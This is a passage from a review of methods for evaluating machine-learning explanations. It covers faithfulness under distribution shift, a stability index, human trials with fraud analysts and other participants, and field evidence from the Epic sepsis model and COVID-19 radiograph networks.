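Lim and colleagues score explanations with a version of comprehensiveness. They feed the rebuilt activation into the network, remove the 32 most important features, and record how far the network's raw score for the target word falls. They divide this fall by the size of the change when all the features are removed. A result of 1 means removing the 32 features lowers the word's score as much as removing every feature.

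By this measure the repair works well. It raised the score in all 12 combinations of two models, two explainers and three kinds of new text, and it beat full retraining on the new text in 11 of them. The main results don't include the score on familiar text, but an appendix does. For transcoders, the figures are:

| Model and text | Gap | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
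| GPT-2 Small, familiar text | 5.89 | 1.011 | 1.109 |
| GPT-2 Small, newer web text | 6.17 | 1.017 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 9.79 | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that induce false answers | 9.97 | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, familiar text | 7.73 | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web text | 8.72 | 1.091 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 10.75 | 0.828 | 1.652 |
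| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false answers | 10.46 | 1.021 | 1.693 |

(The gaps are for the dictionary before repair, with r = 64 and a maximum of 11.3.)

Before repair, only one of the six scores on new text is lower than the same model's score on familiar text. On financial filings, GPT-2's gap grew by two thirds, but its score did not fall. Scores on different texts are not strictly comparable, because the next word may depend on a few features in one kind of text and on many in another. The table therefore does not prove that shift is harmless, but it shows little sign of the general loss of faithfulness that the repair is meant to reverse.

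The repair also raised the scores on familiar text. Lim and colleagues attribute this to slight differences in geometry even between samples of the same text, but refitting may improve this metric whether or not anything has shifted. Lim and colleagues also chose the repair's settings separately for each new kind of text, partly based on this same score on held-out examples, and the main comparisons have no error bars.

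The most direct test of the geometric explanation is to close the gap and do nothing else. Lim and colleagues did this for the GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts that induce false answers, using a smaller number of directions, for which the maximum gap is 8:

| Dictionary | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

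Removing the gap completely gave the worst score of the four. Refitting alone provided half of the total improvement but left most of the gap. These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns the energy that a set of directions misses, because a feature-level explanation also depends on which direction belongs to which feature. After the rotation, the dictionary covers the right space, but the unchanged encoder may assign a feature a strength that no longer suits its new direction.

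Rotation sometimes raised the score. All the published results for sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 use rotation alone, and on financial filings the score rose from 0.667 to 0.809. The rotation in those tests kept 512 of the 768 dimensions, which is a much gentler change. The gap therefore seems to be one of several influences on the score, and faithfulness still has to be measured even when the gap is low.

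A large gap also doesn't mean that an explanation is bad. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the gap is 9.76 even on the familiar text, before any shift. Two random sets of 64 directions in 768 dimensions would have a gap of about 10.8, so the dictionary's main directions hardly overlap with the active ones. But the dictionary has 24,576 columns, so it can probably still rebuild most activations with its other directions, which the gap doesn't measure.

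Comprehensiveness scores above 1 are hard to interpret. They occur when the features that remain after the removal count against the target word. At a score of 1.0, the 32 removed features already account for the whole effect, so a rise to 1.6 could simply mean that the remaining features oppose the word more strongly, rather than that the explanation is more faithful. (The rescaled score of Edin and colleagues cannot exceed 1.) When Lim and colleagues fitted the repair on 512 activations instead of 2,048, comprehensiveness rose from 0.963 to 1.034, but replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones disturbed the network's predictions about 27 times as much. Removing features also creates unnatural activations, just as removing pixels creates unnatural photographs.

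Individual examples can overstate how much a repair helps. For a prompt that should continue with "American", Lim and colleagues selected three features by their effect under the new dictionary. The features' combined effect opposed nationality words under the old dictionary (−0.55) and favoured them under the new one (+1.39). When they selected features using the old dictionary and tested them on other prompts, the average effect for nationality words rose only from 1.31 to 1.39.

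The experiments also used small models. The largest that Lim and colleagues tried was Llama-3.1-8B, on which the repair raised comprehensiveness only from 0.789 to 0.794. Most of the other experiments in this section used even smaller models, the smallest being the housing network, with 128 hidden units. A larger model may share more of its representations between kinds of text, which would help an old dictionary work on new text, or it may have more specialised representations that the dictionary lacks. We can't predict from these experiments which effect would be stronger in the much larger models now in wide use.

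### Rewarding explanations for staying the same

A different response to shift is to score explainers by how little their explanations change. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of such scores, the Explanation Reliability Index. The member for distribution shift, ERI-D, compares the average attribution in two populations:

ERI-D = 1 / (1 + distance between the two average attributions)

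If the averages are identical, the score is 1. Sengupta and colleagues require the shift to be small and assume that an explainer's output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input. Under that assumption, a small shift can change the average attribution only slightly.

The lender's formula shows that ERI-D can be low even when every attribution is exactly right. Contributions are measured against the average old applicant, so the old applicants' contributions average zero for every feature. The students earn 30 less, owe 30 more and have missed one payment fewer, so their contributions average +6 for income, +15 for debt and −3 for missed payments. The Euclidean distance between these two sets of averages is √(6² + 15² + 3²) = 16.4, which gives an ERI-D of 0.06. The score is low because the students' risk is high for different reasons, although neither the model nor the explainer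 has changed.

Two harmless decisions can raise the score. If the lender writes risk as a fraction instead of in percentage points, the distance falls to 0.164 and ERI-D rises to 0.86. If the explainer uses the students' own averages as their comparison group, their contributions also average zero, and ERI-D is 1. Sengupta and colleagues recomputed scores from their family with three measures of distance and found that explainers kept nearly the same ranking, so the units may matter less for comparing explainers than for judging one, though the choice of comparison group would still matter.

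The objection to robustness tests, that a faithful explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, applies here too, even if the score is restricted to small shifts. Suppose a model adds 12 points of risk once debt exceeds 30 percent of income, and a group of applicants goes from 29 to 31 percent. The shift is small, but the model now treats these people differently, and explanations could stay stable only by omitting the jump. The opposite error is also possible, since in the recession ERI-D would stay at 1 while the model's predictions went wrong.

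Sengupta and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that an explainer that returns the same numbers for every input gets a perfect score but is useless. Such an explainer scored 1.00 on their index for stability over time, and a linear model built on its top features explained none of the variation in the outcome. An explainer based on the model's gradients scored only 0.21, but a linear model built on its top features explained 87 percent of the variation. They conclude that stability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. The lender's students are a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary, at least for ERI-D, because a correct explanation of their applications has to differ from the old explanations.

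Their main experiments, again on fairly small networks, cover input noise, duplicated features, successive moments in time and successive versions of a model. They do not report ERI-D, so its behaviour on real shifts is largely untested. The index makes more sense where nothing relevant has changed. For example, if a table lists the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, an explainer that divides the credit arbitrarily between the two columns is faulty. For distribution shift, an evaluator would first have to establish that the model treats the two populations alike, as Kiourti and colleagues do for pairs of images. Without that check, a change in the average attribution is better used as a warning that the population or the model has changed, as in the monitoring tools covered in a later section.

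## Experiments with people on proxy tasks and real tasks

A faithful and stable explanation may not improve people's decisions, so researchers also test explanations on people who have decisions to make. Two teams with some members in common did this with the same three fraud analysts at the same online shop and reached different conclusions. The set-ups differed in known ways, so comparing the studies is unusually useful for understanding how a conclusion depends on the context of an evaluation.

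### Three analysts and a fraud model

The shop's model gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves most purchases below 500 and declines most above 617, and human analysts review those in between, where the model is least certain. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts judge past purchases, half of them fraudulent, in three stages. In the first stage the analysts saw only the details of the purchase, in the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they also saw an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an explainer for models built from decision trees.

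| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Honest purchases blocked (%) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 |

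With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy was close to chance. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, though the analysts were still most accurate without help from the model.

Jesus and colleagues report that the gain from explanations was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, describe it as significant. A simple test that pools the three explainers gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is below the lenient threshold of 0.10 that Jesus and colleagues used, but they had not planned that test. The result is best treated as weak evidence that explanations helped.

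### Restoring the conditions of the job

In the repeat, Amarasinghe and colleagues tried to match the analysts' real work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 percent among reviewed purchases. They let the analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can on the job, and measured the outcome in money. Each arm had 500 purchases that the analyst judging them had not seen before.

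The fraud rate alone makes a large difference. Accuracy is an average over frauds and honest purchases, so we can reweight the 2021 figures for the new rate in the same way as the faithfulness scores earlier. With data only, the analysts caught 35.9 percent of frauds and approved 84.3 percent of honest purchases, so at a fraud rate of 15 percent their accuracy would be

0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3 = 77.0 percent

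The same calculation gives 72.1 percent with the score and between 78.1 and 80.5 percent with explanations. The result with explanations is now better than with the data alone, although the analysts' behaviour hasn't changed, because they blocked fewer honest purchases when they had explanations and honest purchases now account for most of the average.

This forecast was very accurate for the data-only arm, where the analysts' actual accuracy was 76.6 percent, but ten points too low for the arm with the score, where it was 82.2 percent. Something other than the fraud rate must have changed how they used the score. They may have expected less fraud, sent the hardest cases to a colleague, or learned from the earlier experiment when to trust the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their data cannot separate these causes.

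Accuracy is also an odd measure of performance at this fraud rate, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any arm of the experiment.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = 1 − (realised revenue / possible revenue)

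To calculate it, they estimated the consequences of each decision about a purchase of value v:

- Approving an honest purchase earns v now and, on average, another 3v from the customer's future purchases, for a total of 4v.
- Blocking an honest purchase loses the sale with probability 0.5 and the customer's future purchases with probability 0.1. The expected loss is 0.5v + 0.1 × 3v = 0.8v.
- Approving a fraud costs 3v, which covers the lost goods, fees, possible penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud.
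- Blocking a fraud earns and loses nothing.

Regret is then

(0.8 × value of honest purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest purchases)

(The published formula gives missed fraud a weight of −3 and adds it, which would turn it into a gain. The reported results only make sense if it counts as a loss.)

Suppose an analyst reviews ten $100 purchases, one of them fraudulent, and makes two errors. Blocking an honest customer costs $80, and missing the fraud costs $300. The total is $380 out of a possible $3,600, so the regret is 10.6 percent, with almost four fifths of it due to the missed fraud.

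Some of these weights have better evidence than others. Customers came back 2.3 times within a year on average, which supports the figure for future purchases. Amarasinghe and colleagues could not tell from the data how often a blocked customer pays another way, so they assumed it happens half the time. They chose the weight for missed fraud based on conversations with the analysts after the experiment. They also recalculated regret with many other combinations of weights and found no significant difference between arms with any of them.

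An escalated purchase counts as correctly decided, because the senior analyst investigates carefully and may call the customer, but escalation adds ten minutes to the decision time.

### A more accurate decision that saves no money

| What the analysts saw | Regret (%) | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Seconds per decision | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 79.2 | 5.9 |
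| Data and score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 2.2 |
| … with SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 67.3 | 3.2 |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 65.6 | 2.8 |
| … with LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 57.7 | 2.6 |
| … with random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 56.3 | 1.2 |
| … with irrelevant features | 9.7 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 62.2 | 1.6 |

The score raised the analysts' accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03) but hardly changed regret, because it reduced only the less costly type of error. With the score, the analysts blocked 12.0 percent of honest purchases, compared with 18.7 percent without it, but they caught the same share of frauds.

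Adding any of the three explainers to the score did not significantly change the analysts' regret, accuracy or escalations. The analysts took about 16 seconds longer per decision with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Yet they felt more confident with explanations, saying they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. Their regret was highest with LIME, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

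In 2021, the same analysts had rated LIME the worst explainer for helping them decide quickly. Jesus and colleagues suspected that its explanations were too repetitive, because one feature appeared in nearly 90 percent of them. The analysts answered different questions in the repeat, so they did not exactly contradict themselves, but a developer relying on their ratings would have chosen a different explainer after each experiment.

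The decision times depend heavily on the ten-minute penalty. Escalating 5.9 percent of purchases adds 35 seconds to the average decision, and escalating 2.2 percent adds 13. So about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations. The slowdowns with explanations depend less on the penalty. Without it, SHAP and TreeInterpreter would each still slow the analysts by 10 or 11 seconds.

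### Random and irrelevant explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo arms to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being shown an explanation at all. In one, the explanation listed features chosen at random from those the model uses. In the other, it listed true but useless facts about the purchase, such as the seconds in its timestamp, the last two digits of the card number, or whether the price contained a 4. Each fact was randomly coloured red or green.

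The analysts did about as well with these as with the real explainers, so their performance barely depended on what the explanation contained. Real explanations did not reduce regret. If they had, these arms would have helped to establish whether the explanations' content was responsible.

The analysts noticed that something was wrong. They reported less confidence than with real explanations, and they rated the information as worse than when they had only the purchase data, even though that data was all still on the screen. But they didn't escalate more purchases. They could tell good explanations from bad ones, yet they didn't make better use of the good ones.

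Random features also took up about as much of the analysts' time as real explanations. Once we remove the escalation penalty, random features added 11 seconds per decision compared with the score alone, because six more lines on the screen take time to read whatever they contain.

### How much the null result rules out

An experiment that finds no significant effect may be too small to detect one. Amarasinghe and colleagues used more purchases per arm than the 2021 study, but fewer frauds. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, 500 purchases contain about 75 frauds, while the arms of the earlier study contained about 100 or 150. Regret depends mostly on missed fraud, so making the data realistic also made regret harder to measure.

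We roughly estimate that if every purchase had the same price, chance alone would often shift the difference in regret between two arms by nearly 2 percentage points in either direction. Real prices vary, which widens this margin. Regret with the score alone was 8.9 percent. An explainer that cut it by a tenth would be valuable to a large shop, but this experiment would probably not have detected it. The experiment could also have missed real harm. The analysts caught 49 percent of frauds with the score alone and about 39 percent with the three explainers, a drop that is not significant with so few frauds but would matter a great deal if real. Amarasinghe and colleagues report statistical power only for decision time, where it was almost 70 percent for the comparison between explanations and the score alone.

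The fixed order of the arms is another weakness. All three analysts saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the random and irrelevant features. Practice may explain some of the speed they gained with the score. It cannot explain the slowdown when explanations were added, but novelty could, because the analysts had to get used to a new part of the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end the analysts had learned to ignore explanations that did not help.

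Three people are also too few to represent fraud analysts in general. In interviews afterwards, one said they worked faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another read and double-checked each one. The average slowdown might have been quite different with another three analysts. But these three were all the analysts the shop had for this work, so the sample was complete for a decision about this shop.

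The finding is therefore only that lists of six features did not produce a large improvement for experienced analysts on the cases where the model was least sure. The analysts had no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, and they might have learned to use the explanations better over several months. They asked instead for evidence of how reliable similar explanations had been, and for a screen that put the relevant details in one place.

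### Predicting the AI's answer and making one's own decision

Few researchers have access to professional analysts, so most experiments use a proxy task such as forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether results from such a task match those from a decision task. Participants recruited online saw photographs of 24 meals. In the proxy task, 183 people were told each meal's true fat content and predicted whether an AI would classify the meal as above a given percentage of fat. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content, most with the AI's advice. The AI was simulated and was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

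Both groups saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals the AI had identified as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either could expose a mistake. For instance, the list might include avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

| | Example photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
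| Proxy task: participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People performed equally well with either explanation on the proxy task, but on the decision task the photographs made them much better at catching the AI's mistakes. People preferred the photographs on the proxy task, whereas those making real decisions preferred the other explanation, even though it left them more exposed to the AI's errors.

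Buçinca and colleagues think the difference is due to attention. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can judge a meal with only a glance at the AI's advice. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding, so in the decision task they may have skipped the effort and trusted the AI. In a small follow-up that supports this, eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which forced them to engage with the explanations. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Asking participants to think aloud may therefore change the behaviour under study.

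The decision task also produced evidence that explanations help. Participants were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with its advice alone and 74 percent with advice and explanations (p = 0.02). That p-value is probably too small, because the test treated about 2,000 answers as independent when they came from only 84 people, 19 of whom had advice without explanations. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time.

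### People and models on unfamiliar cases

Both the fraud analysts and the meal judges worked with an AI on the kind of case it was built for. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, added cases from outside the training distribution. They trained simple linear models for three tasks. The first was to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial (using the ICPSR dataset), and the second was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years (using COMPAS). They trained these models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. The third task was to predict a person's profession from a biography, with short biographies as the out-of-distribution cases.

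For each task, 1,296 online participants judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help at all. The table compares its accuracy with that of the model:

| Task | People, familiar (%) | Model, familiar (%) | People, unfamiliar (%) | Model, unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| COMPAS | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Biographies | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

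On familiar cases, people with assistance did worse than the model alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, and for the two groups of defendants it more or less closed. But people with assistance never significantly outperformed the model.

The gap closed mainly because the model got worse. On ICPSR, the model lost 13 points of accuracy, while unaided people lost 5. Participants also agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. This pattern did not hold for biographies.

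An ordinary held-out test therefore understates what people can contribute once the data shift. It is hard to judge from these figures how large the understatement is in practice, because Liu and colleagues chose the age and length limits to make the model's accuracy fall as much as possible.

The explanations remained faithful to the model even where the model did not match the world. They coloured each feature according to its weight in the linear model, and those weights are the same for a defendant of 20 as for one of 50. Participants could in principle have noticed the mismatch from the weights, but some patterns were hard to interpret. In a pilot study, one participant could not see why the model associated violent offences with keeping the terms of release.

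Liu and colleagues also tested an interactive version, in which participants could change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction changed. Participants in the defendant tasks found this more useful, but their decisions did not improve. They were more likely to name age and race as important features, and when they disagreed with the model, they were wrong more often. Every group that saw the model's predictions also saw explanations, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

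### Offline metrics and opinions about film recommendations

A recommender system might explain its choice with "Because you liked *Saving Private Ryan*, starring Tom Hanks, watch *Forrest Gump*". It could instead have named another attribute the two films share, such as their genre (drama) or their costume designer. Zanon, Rocha and Manzato (2023), in *Can Offline Metrics Measure Explanation Goals?*, asked whether offline metrics of the attributes named predict what users think of the explanations. One metric measures how common the named attributes are across all films. Another measures their variety by dividing the number of different attributes by the number of explanations.

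The researchers calculated the metrics for three explainers and then showed 55 people explanations from the two most recent, ExpLOD v2 and PEM, side by side. Each participant chose ten films they liked, received five recommendations with an explanation from each method, and compared the two sets.

The offline metrics still described the explanations well in the experiment. Offline, variety was 0.63 for ExpLOD v2 and 0.94 for PEM. In the experiment, the five explanations contained an average of 3.09 and 4.8 different attributes, or 0.62 and 0.96 per explanation. More participants called PEM's explanations diverse and ExpLOD's familiar than the reverse.

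It is less clear whether the metrics predict anything further. More participants found PEM convincing and informative, while more said that ExpLOD helped them understand the recommendation and trust the system, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Zanon and colleagues conclude that variety improves persuasion and engagement, and that familiar attributes improve trust and transparency. The experiment could not have singled out variety as the cause, because with only two explainers, any metric on which they differ will also line up with any opinion on which they differ. Zanon and colleagues also looked at the 19 participants for whom ExpLOD gave varied explanations too. PEM lost its lead in persuasion among them, which fits their conclusion, but the sample is very small.

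An earlier experiment by other researchers had found PEM ahead on trust as well. Its participants saw one explanation each, whereas participants in the later experiment saw five. Zanon and colleagues suspect that this difference caused the reversal, because people who see only one explanation can't notice repetition. The variety metric can't detect repetition in that case either, because it always equals 1 for a single explanation.

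All of these outcomes are opinions. The fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations that did not measurably improve their decisions, and the meal judges preferred explanations that made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A metric could therefore predict opinions perfectly and still fail to predict whether explanations are useful.

### Simulated users

If real users are scarce, an algorithm might stand in for them. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train an algorithm on exactly the information a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, to answer the question the participant would be asked. Its accuracy on new cases measures how much the explanation reveals about the answer. They tested this on three tasks (forward simulation, finding faults in a model and counterfactual reasoning) and report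 that it identified which explainers would help people in all three.

This is the best evidence in this section that an evaluation without people can predict the result of one with people. The simulation differs from the offline metrics described earlier because it starts from the question the user has to answer. An explainer might work well for finding faults but badly for counterfactual reasoning, and the simulation can show this before anyone pays for an experiment with people.

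But the simulated user always takes the explanation into account. In the meal experiment, an algorithm could have learned that a list with the wrong ingredients signals a wrong answer, while many people accepted the answer anyway. In all three use cases, people have to study the explanation to answer a question about the model, and none involves a decision like the fraud analysts'. A simulation is therefore more convincing evidence that an explainer won't help people than that it will. If a trained algorithm can't extract anything useful from the seconds in a timestamp, an analyst probably can't either.

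Chen and colleagues propose using the method to choose which explanations to include in a study with people. In the study with fraud analysts, it could have removed weak explanations and left more purchases for each remaining arm.

### Tasks where explanations did help

An ideal analyst with full knowledge of a model and a purchase could work out anything contained in an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation can help only because real people fail to use all the information they have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how accurate people could be if they made the best use of the available information, and compares that with how much their accuracy improves when they receive an explanation.

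The paper applies this to two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In both, people could have gained roughly 10 to 15 percent in accuracy compared with having only the AI's prediction, mostly by making better use of the text itself. In the deception task, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

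People have a lot to gain from a model's help in detecting deception. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier studies put unaided people at about 51 percent accuracy, close to guessing, and the model at about 87 percent. The meal judges were in a similar position, at 46 percent against the AI's 75. The fraud analysts, by contrast, were experts reviewing the cases that were hardest for the model. These few experiments can only suggest a pattern, but explanations may help most when the model is far better than the person and the explanation makes its advice more persuasive. That would also explain why the ingredient lists did harm when the AI was wrong.

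*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, also finds that people working with AI do better than people alone, but not better than the stronger of the person and the AI working alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI was stronger than the person (p = 0.007). It was also larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

The last result is the strongest statistical evidence for explanations in this section, but it compares studies that gave explanations with studies that did not. Nobody assigned explanations to studies at random, so the two groups may also differ in their tasks, models and participants. The gain is also measured against people who had no AI at all. A 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues used the same baseline. Five anaesthetists predicted dangerous falls in blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP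 explanations than without either, but Amarasinghe and colleagues object that the model's prediction alone might have been enough.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter standard of evidence than these experiments used, with a threshold of p = 0.005 for new causal claims. It also advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and system. Among the fraud results, the time saved by the score (p = 0.0001) and the fall in escalations (p = 0.003) would meet that threshold. The slowdowns with explanations and the benefit of explanations for the meal judges would not. A lender whose loan officers already see the model's score would need a trial that adds explanations for only some applications, with enough defaults in each group to measure the losses.

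## Observations of deployed systems

Records from systems in everyday use include conditions that nobody planned, whereas a controlled trial covers only those its designers chose. In medicine, these records show that a model's accuracy can differ greatly from the figure its developer reported. There is less evidence on explanations in everyday use, and most of it comes from interviews.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

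Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. More than half of US hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model that estimates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model, where random guessing would give 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12 percent of these involved sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case.

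In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, though Michigan's patients may also have differed from Epic's. Epic's developers counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and they dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Because the definitions differed, Singh did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong.

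Both figures can therefore be right. Epic measured how well the model predicts that clinicians will recognise sepsis, and the Michigan team measured how well it warns them before they do. Redefining the outcome Y changes P(Y given X) even if the patients are the same. Hospitals want the early warning, but the model provided little of it, flagging only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes later research which found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

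One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the possible causes of the model's poor performance. The model was a logistic regression, so its weights would have explained its predictions faithfully. A doctor who saw a weight for antibiotics might have suspected that the model was repeating a colleague's judgement. This is conjecture, because these studies tested predictions, not explanations. Even a perfect explanation could not have provided the figure of 0.63, because calculating it requires knowing which patients developed sepsis.

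The first model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

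Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. So a model can perform about as well at other hospitals as its developer reported, although we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new design and how much from the local tuning.

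The AUC transferred better than the alert threshold. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those thresholds, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The study left out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count.

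### Radiographs that revealed their source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could recognise the disease in chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their first dataset, like those of the earlier groups, combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Because the positive and negative images came from different sources, a network could score well by recognising the source.

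The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources and much worse on images from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the AUCs, which appear here beside those for sepsis:

| Model | AUC on the developer's own data | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in Michigan |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems, after local tuning |
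| Radiograph network trained on the mixed sources | 0.992 | 0.76 on the Spanish images |
| Radiograph network trained on the Spanish images | 0.995 | 0.70 on the mixed sources |

(The radiograph networks were research copies that no hospital used.)

On the Spanish images, the network trained on the mixed sources lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The Spanish dataset counted anyone with a positive laboratory test as having COVID-19, even if the radiograph looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether this difference in definition explained the loss, but the gap remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

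The attributions computed for each image's pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two image sources. They also highlighted arrows drawn on published images, and the image edges.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the letters mattered by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them for the positive image by 5.63. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. Deletion tests usually lack this control, which is needed because pasting anything into a radiograph makes it unnatural. The random patches do so too, so the extra effect must come from the letters.

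This case counts in favour of explanations. The held-out score of 0.992 did not reveal the fault, and even a test at a new hospital may miss a similar fault. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex or position in radiographs from other hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could still work there. Attributions could expose such a shortcut before a hospital used the model.

But the attributions did not do this alone. Poor results on the Spanish images had already raised suspicion, and the swaps were needed to confirm the cause. Groups that developed earlier COVID-19 systems had also published attributions, but for only one to three images each, and DeGrave thinks so few were unlikely to reveal errors.

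Researchers have also found similar faults without using attributions. DeGrave describes a skin-cancer system, approved for sale in Europe, that relied partly on a violet surgical dye. Investigators discovered this by comparing the system's outputs before and after they marked patients' skin. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each detect one shortcut. These classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of one public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This check doesn't require model explanations, and developers can run it before training a diagnostic model.

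### Who uses explanations, and how they judge them

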